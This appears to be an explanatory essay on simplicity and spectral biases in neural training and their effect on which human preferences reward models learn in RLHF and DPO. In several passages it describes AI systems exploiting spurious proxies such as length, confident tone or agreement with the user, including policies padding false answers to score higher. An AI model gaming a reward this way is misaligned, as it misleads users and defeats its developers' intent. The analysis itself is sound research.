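# Simplicity biases of neural training and which human values they recover

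## Reward models and what preference data leave open

A modern neural network has so many parameters that many different functions would fit its training data about equally well. Gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the network's error, tends to produce one of the simpler ones. Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias, though they measure simplicity in several ways that do not always agree.

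The bias towards simplicity matters in practice when developers train chatbots and other AI systems based on language models. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they collect people's judgements about which of two answers is better and train a network, the reward model, to score answers in line with those judgements. The AI system then learns to produce answers that score highly. But many scoring rules agree with any given set of judgements. Some track accuracy or helpfulness, while others track features that are easier to detect and happened to accompany those qualities, such as length, a confident tone or agreement with the user. Which kind of rule the reward model learns depends partly on which is simpler for the network.

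### From comparisons to a score

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People can tell a good answer from a bad one much more easily than they can write a good one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives this as a main reason comparisons work so well as training data.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, which set the pattern for later systems. The team hired about 40 contractors and gathered some 33,000 prompts (the questions or instructions that a user types) for the reward model. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. To save money, the team had most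 comparisons judged by only one contractor each.

The reward model is itself a language model with one alteration. Ouyang and colleagues removed the final layer, which normally turns the network's internal state into probabilities for the next word, and had the network output a single number instead. That number becomes a prediction through a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is then

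P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives A 73%, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the average of this loss over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

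The loss is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the preferred response scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. The formula does not include the annotator's reasons. Some developers collect graded judgements, for instance on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but Lambert notes that they commonly convert even these to binary labels before training.

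### From a score to a policy

The policy is the model that produces the responses. In the last stage of RLHF it writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that the policy maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

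Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same probability under the starting model. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how strongly it is penalized. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. Most implementations still used the penalty in 2026, according to Lambert.

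A separate reward model turns out to be dispensable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities for each prompt so that they add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

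Z(x) takes a great deal of computation, but it is the same for both responses in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so Z(x) cancels. The loss is then the same as before, with β log[π / π_ref] in place of the score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises this loss by adjusting the policy directly, and the log-ratio serves as an implicit reward. This makes the engineering much simpler, but DPO fits the same pairs through the same formula, so anything the pairs leave ambiguous for an explicit reward model is also ambiguous for DPO.

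### What people value, what developers meant, what annotators clicked

A reward model whose scores predict new labels from the same annotators might have learned what people value, what the developers meant to reward in this task, or merely what the annotators clicked. These three things can differ a lot.

In an earlier project, labelers had rated summaries highly that the researchers found fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues responded by giving their labelers detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73%. Careful management had succeeded in bringing the labelers' choices about as close to the researchers' intentions as those intentions were to each other. But the researchers' disagreements also mean that even one small team of developers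 did not share a single intention.

The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data put helpfulness to the user first, but for the final evaluation they were told to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness, which the researchers really cared about. Ouyang and colleagues had left the harder design decisions about conflicts between these aims for later. A reward model that reproduced the training labels perfectly would therefore still have missed part of what the researchers valued. They write that their procedure matches the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people" and not to human values in any broader sense. Even within that group, two contractors agreed only about 73% of the time.

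A reward model is thus a proxy, a quantity that developers reward in place of the one they intend. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) similarly describes the model as approximating a human preference function that nobody can observe. An intended feature is an attribute of a response that people mean to reward, such as accuracy. A spurious feature is an attribute that is correlated with preferred responses in the training data but that people don't mean to reward.

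*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a more exact version of the last definition: a feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. Length is spurious in this sense if two answers that differ only in length deserve the same score. This is true for some tasks but not for others. In summarisation, brevity is part of the job, and Stiennon and colleagues point out that a shorter or a longer summary may be better depending on how one weighs conciseness against coverage.

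Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) assume in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* that human preferences would stay the same if only the spurious features changed. Yet one source of spurious features they cite is annotators who favour longer answers of equal quality. These statements are consistent only if "preferences" means people's considered judgement and not the answers they click on, so the definition already relies on the distinction between these targets.

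### What comparisons cannot settle

Adding a term that depends only on the prompt to a reward model's score changes none of the preferences it predicts. If every response to a question about cookery gains five points, the difference between any two responses to that question stays the same, so no number of comparisons could reveal the change. Rafailov and colleagues prove that the best policy also stays the same, because the extra term multiplies the weight of every response to that prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are divided by the normalizing constant Z(x).

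So this ambiguity is mostly harmless. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) give a general test of whether an ambiguity matters for a particular use, which is whether all the reward functions compatible with the data lead to the same result. A term that depends only on the prompt passes this test for policy training, but it fails for taking the median score of several reward models, because each may have learned a different term. Doubling every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as halving β, so two reward models can rank every pair identically and still produce different policies, as Lamparth and colleagues note.

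Features that occur together in the training data cause far more trouble. A task is *underspecified* when two features are so closely correlated in the data that nothing in it shows which one will remain relevant. In one demonstration from *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022), three models for answering questions about images gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different visual clues, so ordinary accuracy figures would hardly have distinguished them.

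Such models give different rewards under distribution shift, when the features that occur and how they combine change between training and use. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer, Alice, who specifies a robot's reward by terrain type and does not think of lava. In the training environment, her specified reward leads to much the same behaviour as the one she intended. On lava, the specified reward takes an arbitrary value, whereas the intended reward would have been a penalty.

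Policy training itself causes distribution shift for reward models, because it moves responses away from those that annotators compared and towards whatever scores highly. To measure how much this matters, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task on the same data, using five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each, with only the random seeds varied. The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out pairs from the training distribution. At the largest of three sizes, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when each model picked the best of 16 new responses, two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue, at every size.

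Some of that disagreement must come from near-ties among the sixteen candidates. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored a model's picks markedly lower than models from the same run did, and near-ties would not produce that pattern. Agreement between the models fell further when reinforcement learning trained the policy to score well with one of them, especially under a weak KL penalty. The experiment does not identify which features each model relied on, but it does show that the preference data did not fully determine what the models learned and that the pretraining seed influenced it.

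Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method choose one rule over others that fit the data equally well. In a neural network, it can come from the architecture, the pretrained parameters, or the way gradient descent updates them. Simplicity bias is the inductive bias of neural networks towards functions that are simple under some stated measure of complexity.

### An example with accuracy and length

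In an invented set of 1,000 preference pairs, the two answers in each pair differ in accuracy and length, and the annotator always chose the more accurate one. In 900 pairs the more accurate answer is also longer, perhaps because a proper explanation takes more words. In the other 100 it is shorter. Accuracy is the intended feature and length is the spurious one. The rule "prefer accurate" reproduces all 1,000 labels, and "prefer long" reproduces 900.

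Suppose the reward model gives *a* points to the more accurate answer in a pair and *b* points to the longer one. The preferred answer then leads by *a* + *b* points in the 900 pairs and by *a* − *b* in the other 100. Models with *a* = 3 and *b* = 0, *a* = 0 and *b* = 3, and *a* = *b* = 1.5 all give a lead of 3 on the 900 pairs, so those pairs cannot distinguish them. On the remaining 100, the leads are 3, −3 and 0. Only these pairs, a tenth of the data, provide evidence against "prefer long". The same holds for DPO in the simple case that Moya and colleagues analyse, where the policy's log-probabilities are linear in the features, up to a constant for each prompt. The DPO loss then becomes a logistic regression on these same feature differences.

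The labels do favor accuracy over length. A model that uses length alone does best when it gives the longer answer a lead of about 2.2 points. Its average loss is then 0.33, a little less than half the 0.69 of a model that gives every answer the same score. A model that uses accuracy can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero by raising *a*. Less careful annotators might erase this advantage. If they had chosen the longer answer in 50 of the 100 disputed pairs, each rule would match 950 labels, and the best-fitting score would give the two features equal weight.

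On new pairs in which length and accuracy are uncorrelated, "prefer accurate" is always right and "prefer long" is right half the time. A policy could also raise its score under "prefer long" by padding false answers. But "prefer accurate" is much harder to compute, because the network must work out whether a claim about tax law or chemistry is true, while "prefer long" takes little more than a word count. The question is which rule, or which blend of the two, gradient descent will reach when the intended rule fits every label but is hard to compute, and the easy one gets one label in ten wrong.

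## What makes a function simple for a neural network

"Prefer long" is simpler than "prefer accurate" in the loose sense that it takes less work to compute. Computer scientists have an exact notion of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given string. A string of a million zeros has very low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost always has a complexity close to a million bits, because no program that prints it is much shorter than the list of flips.

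The measure also applies to any function that a finite table of outputs can describe. A Boolean function takes a fixed number of yes-or-no inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. Seven inputs can combine in 2^7 = 128 ways, so a string of 128 bits can describe any Boolean function of seven inputs. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3.4 × 10^38.

### Measuring simplicity

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity, written K, for every string. If one could, a second program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds some number N. Writing N down takes few bits, so for a large enough N the second program is shorter than N bits. Because that program is a description of the string it prints, the string's complexity would be less than N, but the program prints only a string whose complexity exceeds N.

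Researchers therefore use compression algorithms as a stand-in. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm of 1976 reads a string from left to right and cuts it into "words", ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. Repetitive strings yield few words. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, turn the count into a score:

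K_LZ(x) = log₂(n) · [W(x) + W(x reversed)] / 2.

Here n is the length of the string and W is the number of words. A string of identical bits scores log₂(n), so a constant function scores 7 when the string has 128 bits. At the same length, the alternating string 0101… has three words ("0", "1" and one long repetition), so it scores 3 × 7 = 21. Most random strings score well over 100.

The Lempel-Ziv stand-in misses some regularities. A short program can print the digits of π, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor can't compress them any better than random digits. The score also depends on the order in which the table lists the inputs, which is not a property of the function, though Valle Pérez and colleagues judged the effect negligible for simple orderings such as counting up in binary. They tried several other measures, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. The measures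 were correlated but differed in the regularities they picked up, and it remained an open question which of them best captures real-world regularity.

### How often random parameters produce a function

Before training, developers set a network's parameters at random, and the network already computes some function. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that this function is f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[the network with parameters θ computes f] · p(θ) dθ,

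where p(θ) is the distribution of the random parameters and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. P(f) is thus the share of parameter space that f occupies. If all Boolean functions of seven inputs had equal shares, each would have a probability of 3 × 10^(−39), and nobody would ever see the same one twice. But when Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled a network with two hidden layers of 40 units each, some functions came up again and again. Extrapolating from the observed frequencies, they estimated that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude.

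The frequent functions were simple ones, in line with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b depend on the network but not on f. The idea behind it is that an efficient code gives an outcome of probability 2^(−k) a label about k bits long. Anyone who knows the architecture and the distribution of the parameters can reconstruct this code, so the architecture plus the label is a complete description of f. If f has a high probability, its label is short and f must be simple, apart from the bits that describe the architecture. Those are few, since they grow only with the logarithm of the number of inputs n, whereas a typical function takes 2^n bits. The constant a comes in when a computable measure such as K_LZ replaces true Kolmogorov complexity.

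The bound only implies that complex functions cannot be common. Valle Pérez and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee that a network has any bias at all, so they had to check for one by sampling.

A bias of this kind can still be too weak, because complex functions are so numerous. There are 2^K programs of K bits, so the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If their probabilities lie near the ceiling, the total probability of all functions with complexity K is about

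2^K · 2^(−aK + b) = 2^((1 − a)K + b).

When a = 1, the two exponentials cancel, and random parameters are about as likely to give a simple function as a complex one. When a = 0.9, each function of complexity 20 is still 2^90 times as probable as each function of complexity 120, but the functions of complexity 120 are together about 1,000 times as probable as those of complexity 20.

### What happens when the bias weakens

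Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (*Nature Communications*, January 2025), tested how much this difference matters. They used a network with seven Boolean inputs and ten layers of width 40. Each unit applied the tanh function, an S-shaped curve, to its summed input. The strength of the simplicity bias in this kind of network depends on the spread of the random weights, so the team could weaken the bias without changing the architecture.

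They drew 10^8 random sets of parameters at each of several weight scales. At scale 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, as the formula predicts for a = 1. At scale 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function, but the network mostly produced complex functions because there were so many more of them.

The team then chose target functions of varying complexity and trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors on those. About 2 × 10^19 functions agree with any set of 64 labels, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the remaining 64 inputs. Across 1,000 random starts for each target, the scale-1 network predicted the remaining outputs of simple targets far better than the scale-8 network, but both did badly on very complex targets.

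The two networks also erred in opposite directions. Training at scale 8 usually ended on a function more complex than the target, while the most common result at scale 1 was a function simpler than the target. In a reward model, the error to worry about is learning a function that is too simple.

Bayes' rule explains much of this pattern. Among functions that fit every training label, the probability of f given the data is P(f) divided by a constant, so the prior alone determines their ranking. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs fits 64 random training examples with probability 0.9^64, or about one in 850. Mingard and colleagues multiplied such probabilities by the measured prior and got distributions of complexity close to those from gradient descent at both weight scales.

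In another test they discarded every function above a chosen complexity limit. As they raised the limit, the learner with no bias made steadily more errors. The scale-1 network's error hardly changed once the limit was above the target's complexity. This network could express the complex functions, but training rarely produced them.

### From seven inputs to a language model

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the seven-input network "extremely unrealistic" and recommended rejection. The authors replied that physicists had learned about magnetism from an equally simple model, the Ising model, and that calculations for infinitely wide networks gave very similar results. The other two referees recommended publication, and one praised the choice of a problem small enough to control. The paper also tested networks on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, where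 larger weight scales again made generalisation worse. Those systems were too big for the full Bayesian calculation, so the tests show a similar pattern but don't confirm the prediction.

The reply deals fairly well with the objection about size, but applying the result to reward models raises other difficulties. A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so the relevant prior differs from the one for random weights. Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the pretraining seed affects what reward models learn is consistent with this. Human labels also contain errors, whereas every label in the Boolean experiments was correct. The logic of the argument still applies. When many functions fit the data, the ones that occupy more of the reachable parameter space have an advantage.

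Transformers, the architecture behind language models, have their own bias. Much of the work on it measures simplicity by sensitivity, meaning how often the output changes when one input bit changes. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer has some input on which changing any single bit leaves the output the same. Functions without any such input occupy zero volume in parameter space. One of them is FIRST, which outputs the first bit and is about as simple as a function can be by Kolmogorov complexity. The paper predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn it.

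*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes a practical drawback of the low-sensitivity bias. Its experiments trained transformers on 3,200 random functions that depend on only a few input bits, with noise added to the inputs. The more the true function's sensitivity exceeded that of the best predictor from noisy inputs, the worse the transformers tended to be at recovering it. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues, however, that average sensitivity fails to capture the simplicity that language models show, partly because the first and last tokens (the words or word fragments that a model processes) consistently have the most influence.

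### Where the bias comes from

Researchers disagree about what produces simplicity bias. Valle Pérez and colleagues attribute it to the map from parameters to functions. They argue that most parameter settings produce simple functions, so almost any search method will find them. They assumed that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small batch of data, samples the solutions with zero training error almost uniformly. But they noticed that the weights of networks trained this way varied much less than they had assumed in their calculation, and suggested that SGD might add a helpful bias of its own.

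One way to separate the two explanations is to remove gradient descent and draw parameters at random until a network fits the training data. In 2024 Peleg and Hein did this with up to 32 training examples and got networks that generalised worse than SGD's. In 2026 Yang and colleagues used far more data and a different way of estimating volumes, and found that typical solutions were often as good as SGD's. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026), Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko suspected that the amount of data explained the contradiction. They studied image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, and used a sampling method from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy.

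With 30 training images, gradient descent beat the typical random solution by 21 to 30 percentage points of test accuracy, depending on the network and dataset. With 600 images, the lead was 5 to 14 points. The lead did not shrink with every increase in data, and it never vanished. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent matters most when data are scarce and that the volumes matter more as data accumulate. Their networks had at most about 152,000 weights, so these figures can't be used to estimate how much data a large reward model would need.

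The volumes depend on the network's architecture. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) measured the complexity of untrained networks with random weights. Networks with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, computed simple functions at every depth and weight scale. With tanh or sine units, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which let a signal skip a layer, lowered complexity, as did layer normalization, which rescales signals within the network. Multiplying signals together, as transformers do in their attention layers, raised complexity.

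An untrained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, produced fairly repetitive, compressible text on average, and replacing its activation function (the curve that each unit applies to its input) changed how compressible the text was. In the same study, a network built with no bias towards low frequencies (slowly varying functions) could be trained by gradient descent but was practically useless on new data. This is strong evidence against the idea that gradient descent produces simple functions whatever the architecture.

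A simplicity bias is not always an advantage. In one of the 2024 experiments, the training images paired a handwritten digit with a band of colour, and both predicted the label. Networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on the colour. Networks with an intermediate bias learned the digit best, and accuracy on the digit fell again as the bias weakened further.

Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, looked for more such cases by having an algorithm design the activation function for each task to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, it found curves close to those already in wide use. For predicting numerical values, for spreadsheet-like data and for modular arithmetic, it found curves that led to more complex functions and better results. The team also trained networks on collages of a digit and a photograph, either of which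 predicted the label. A standard ReLU network used only the digit and scored at chance when only the photograph was informative. Other activation functions could shift networks towards the photograph early in training, but after enough steps the networks relied mainly on the simpler features again.

In July 2026 the same group extended the method to transformers, replacing the standard nonlinear components with ones fitted to a particular dataset (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*). On four-digit addition and nested arithmetic, the altered transformers learned two to three times as fast, but many of these designs did worse than a standard transformer on other algorithmic tasks. On English text and computer code the gains were small, and they carried over from one dataset to another. Standard transformers therefore seem to have a bias that suits language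 much better than calculation. If this holds at scale, a reward model would learn to recognise fluent prose more easily than correct arithmetic. But the experiments were tiny by the standards of current models, and Teney and colleagues accept that the effects of architecture may vanish with more data.

The training objective may also favour simple functions. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, and *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that minimising the size of the weights is by itself a very strong bias towards functions with short programs.

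These explanations are compatible. The architecture determines how much of parameter space each function occupies, and the optimiser and the penalty determine which parts of that space training reaches. Changing the optimiser may therefore not be enough to stop a reward model from relying on length.

### Many parameter settings for one function

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameters can produce the same behaviour, describes these volumes more locally. A solution is *degenerate* if some changes to its parameters leave its behaviour unchanged. For small ε, the region around a solution where the loss is within ε of the minimum has a volume roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient.

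If a model has parameters u and v and its loss is u² + v², the region where the loss is at most ε is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is instead u², v has no effect and the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is ½. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the disc by a factor of 100 but the strip by only a factor of 10. The degenerate solution therefore keeps more of its volume as ε decreases.

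In Bayesian inference, a solution's weight after n examples is roughly proportional to e^(−nL) · n^(−λ), where L is its average loss. If two solutions have equal loss, the more degenerate one has the smaller λ and so gets more weight. With 10,000 examples, a λ smaller by ½ makes a solution about 100 times as probable. *Patterning* (2026) describes λ as a measure of complexity that determines which of several equally accurate algorithms Bayesian inference favours. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) connects λ with compression by proving that it enters the length of a code for the data and the model together, intuitively because a parameter that hardly affects the loss can be stored with few digits.

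Strictly, this theory applies to a Bayesian learner, which weighs every parameter setting at once. Gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, so the theory explains why degenerate solutions are easy to reach but does not guarantee that training will find the most degenerate one.

### Simplicity is relative to a language

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. By the invariance theorem, switching languages changes it by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can dominate the complexity of a particular function, since one can always invent a language in which a single symbol stands for that function. Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff induction* that a fixed string's complexity can differ by an arbitrarily large amount between two languages.

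He also concludes that every learning method has a bias towards simplicity in *some* language, because any prior P(f) defines a code in which f takes −log₂ P(f) bits. The claim that neural networks favour simple functions is therefore empty unless it refers to a measure of simplicity defined independently of the network.

The Boolean experiments pass this test because Lempel-Ziv complexity is defined without reference to neural networks. But Mingard and colleagues also see a resemblance to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to shorter programs. Sterkenburg doubts that this comparison explains anything. He thinks they have found one bias that matches one kind of compressor, and that it remains to find out which data the bias suits. His objection seems right for reward models. Several measures agreed about which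 128-bit tables are simple, but that is no reason to expect them to agree about accuracy and length in written answers. Two measures already diverge widely on FIRST.

A program that receives text as a sequence of tokens can encode "prefer long" in very few bits. Encoding "prefer accurate" takes far more, because the program has to contain the relevant facts or some way of working them out.

The comparison changes if the program can call on a pretrained language model. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program for a function when the program can use some other object without counting that object's length. If the model has already learned the relevant facts and its internal state includes a quantity that tracks whether a statement is true, the rule "prefer accurate" only has to read that quantity, and it may take barely more bits than "prefer long". If the internal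 state tracks what most people believe, or what sounds authoritative, the short rule rewards that instead. How easily a given pretrained model can detect a feature, called the feature's extractability, thus depends on the model as much as on the feature, and truth may be simple only for a model that already represents it.

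## Spectral bias: smooth patterns are learned first

Developers train a network for a limited number of steps, so the result depends partly on what gradient descent fits early. Gradient descent usually fits the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying ones, a tendency known as spectral bias. A reward model might therefore learn general preferences early in training, and exceptions to them late or incompletely.

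### Frequency on real data

A function of a single number can be written as a sum of sine waves. The frequency of each wave is the number of times it oscillates over a given interval. A gentle slope consists mostly of low frequencies, while a narrow spike needs many high ones.

Sine waves are much less useful for inputs with thousands of dimensions. Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022), in *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, point out that the number of examples needed to tell even low frequencies apart grows exponentially with the dimension. They use a definition that works for any finite set of examples. It starts from a measure of similarity k(x, z), which shrinks as x and z move apart, and replaces the value of f at each example with a weighted sum over all the examples:

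(Kf)(x) = Σ_z k(x, z) · f(z).

This operation multiplies certain functions, called eigenfunctions, by a constant, called the eigenvalue. If an eigenfunction varies slowly, its values at neighbouring examples are nearly equal and reinforce each other in the sum, so the eigenvalue is large. If its sign alternates between neighbours, the terms mostly cancel and the eigenvalue is small. High-frequency functions are thus those that change a lot between similar examples, and which functions qualify depends on how similarity is measured.

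### Why some errors shrink faster

A small change δθ in a network's parameters changes its output at x by about ∇f(x) · δθ, where ∇f(x) lists the effect of each parameter on that output. Suppose training minimises half the squared error. A gradient step on example z then moves the parameters by −η · e(z) · ∇f(z), where e(z) is the output minus the target and η is the learning rate. The output at x changes by

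−η · K(x, z) · e(z), where K(x, z) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(z).

K is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much a step on one example also moves the output on another. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, K stays constant during training. The errors on all examples, collected in a vector e, then follow de/dt = −ηKe. Along each eigenfunction of K, the error evolves independently of the rest:

error_i(t) = error_i(0) · exp(−η · λ_i · t),

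where λ_i is the eigenvalue. Yang, Ajay and Agrawal (2022) derive this in *Overcoming the Spectral Bias of Neural Value Approximation*. A component with eigenvalue 1 falls to 1% of its initial size after a time of 4.6/η. A component with eigenvalue 0.01 takes 100 times as long, and at time 4.6/η about 95% of it remains.

In common networks, smooth eigenfunctions have large eigenvalues. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), eigenvalues fall polynomially with frequency for ReLU networks and exponentially for infinitely smooth activation functions, which makes high frequencies prohibitively slow to learn while the kernel stays fixed. Hong and colleagues analysed a simplified ReLU network with n hidden units and found that the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows as n⁴, but stays bounded for a triangular activation function called Hat. When they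 trained networks on sin(x) + sin(3x) + sin(5x), the ReLU and tanh networks showed spectral bias and the Hat network did not.

*Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026) argues that the bias is towards the dataset's principal modes, the patterns along which its examples vary most. On this view, networks learn low frequencies first when those patterns happen to be smooth.

### Experiments on waves and images

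Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) gave an early demonstration in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, where they trained a six-layer ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest. Random changes to the trained parameters damaged the high-frequency parts much more than the low-frequency ones. Rahaman and colleagues infer that the parameters expressing high frequencies occupy a small volume of parameter space, which fits the earlier finding that simple functions take up most of it.

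They also added a wave to the labels of handwritten digits. A slow wave worsened performance on held-out images. A fast wave hardly affected the best score, because the network learned the digits before the wave. This delay helped because the wave was noise. If the wave had been a real exception to the rule, and a developer had stopped training at the best score, the network would not have learned it.

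The shape of the data can weaken the bias. In another experiment, the inputs lay on a flower-shaped curve in the plane, and the network had to predict a wave that ran along the curve. High-frequency waves were easier to learn when the curve had more petals. A point travelling along the curve swings in and out with every petal, so a function that varies gently across the plane can rise and fall quickly along the curve.

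Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, took similar measurements on modern image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks fitted slow waves in the labels almost immediately but had not fitted the fastest ones after 250 passes through the data. The team also gradually blended pairs of photographs and recorded how the output changed. During training, the output came to change more smoothly between images of the same class and more sharply between images of different classes. This difference was larger in more accurate networks.

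Networks can therefore learn sharp boundaries where the data require them. But CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, while a narrow exception may appear in only a few preference pairs. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues cite earlier work that found that networks learn faster where training examples are denser.

### Sensitivity and parity

For text, which consists of discrete tokens, theorists often study Boolean functions and their sensitivity. Averaged over all inputs x, sensitivity is the number of single-bit flips that change the output:

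I(f) = Σ_i P(f(x) ≠ f(x with bit i flipped)).

Parity records whether the number of ones is odd, so flipping any bit changes it, and its sensitivity on 101 bits is 101. The majority function outputs the more common bit. A flip can change that output only when the numbers of ones and zeros differ by one, and the function's sensitivity is about 8.

Sensitivity is related to frequency. If bits and outputs take the values +1 and −1, every function is a weighted sum of parities over subsets S of the bits. Writing f̂(S) for the weights,

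I(f) = Σ_S |S| · f̂(S)².

The squared weights add up to one, so sensitivity is the average size of the subsets, weighted by those squares. The number of bits in a parity corresponds to frequency.

Noise stability measures what happens when all the bits may change at once. If y is a noisy copy of x and ρ is the correlation between each bit and its copy, then

Stab_ρ(f) = E[f(x) · f(y)] = Σ_S ρ^|S| · f̂(S)².

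At ρ = 0.9, 5% of the bits flip. A function that copies one input bit has a stability of 0.9, while the parity of 20 bits has a stability of 0.12, so its outputs on x and y agree 56% of the time. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* uses a continuous version of this measure to bound the high-frequency part of four trained language models, including GPT-2 and Google's Gemma. By these estimates, patterns that depend jointly on at least 15 of 256 tokens contributed very little to the models' outputs. In the same paper, a small transformer learning a parity of two or three bits became less noise-stable during training until it matched the target, as spectral bias predicts.

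Parities of more bits can take far longer to learn. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained small transformers on the parity of nine bits hidden among 18. With 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, they did no better than guessing, even on the training data, but with 100,000 steps they classified new inputs perfectly.

Extra training time does not always help. *Trapped by simplicity* constructs a case in which two functions predict the labels from noisy inputs almost equally well, but the one that generated the labels is much more sensitive to changes in the input. Transformers converged on the smoother function. With an added penalty for low sensitivity, they could recover the true one, but only within a narrow range of penalty strengths.

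### Broad preferences and narrow exceptions

A preference for polite answers is smooth, since most small edits leave an answer about as polite as before. But a rule such as "help with chemistry, except for a few requests" requires the score of a helpful answer to drop steeply within a group of similar requests.

Suppose the requests on a topic lie on a circle of circumference 1, with similar requests close together. Helpful answers should lose 10 points within a stretch of length 0.02 and nothing elsewhere. A model that has fitted every frequency up to 5 and none above it subtracts only 2.2 points in the middle of that stretch, and it also subtracts 1.3 points from answers to harmless requests 0.05 away from the middle. The model has to fit frequencies up to about 50 to capture 90% of the exception, measured by squared size.

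Spectral bias predicts that reward models learn broad preferences early and narrow exceptions late. If training stops too soon, the boundaries of those exceptions would be blurred, and the model would score dangerous answers too high and similar but useful ones too low. This prediction is an inference from the theory. No published experiment appears to have split a reward model's score into frequencies and tracked them through training.

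The derivation assumed squared error, but reward models usually minimise the Bradley-Terry loss. Under that loss, a pair's influence on the score is proportional to σ(−m), where m is the preferred response's score minus the other's. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by two points has about 7.4 times the influence of a pair that it ranks correctly by two points. Unlearned exceptions therefore gain relative weight as the model learns the broad preference. This should shorten the delay in learning them, but may not remove it if they make up a tiny share of the pairs.

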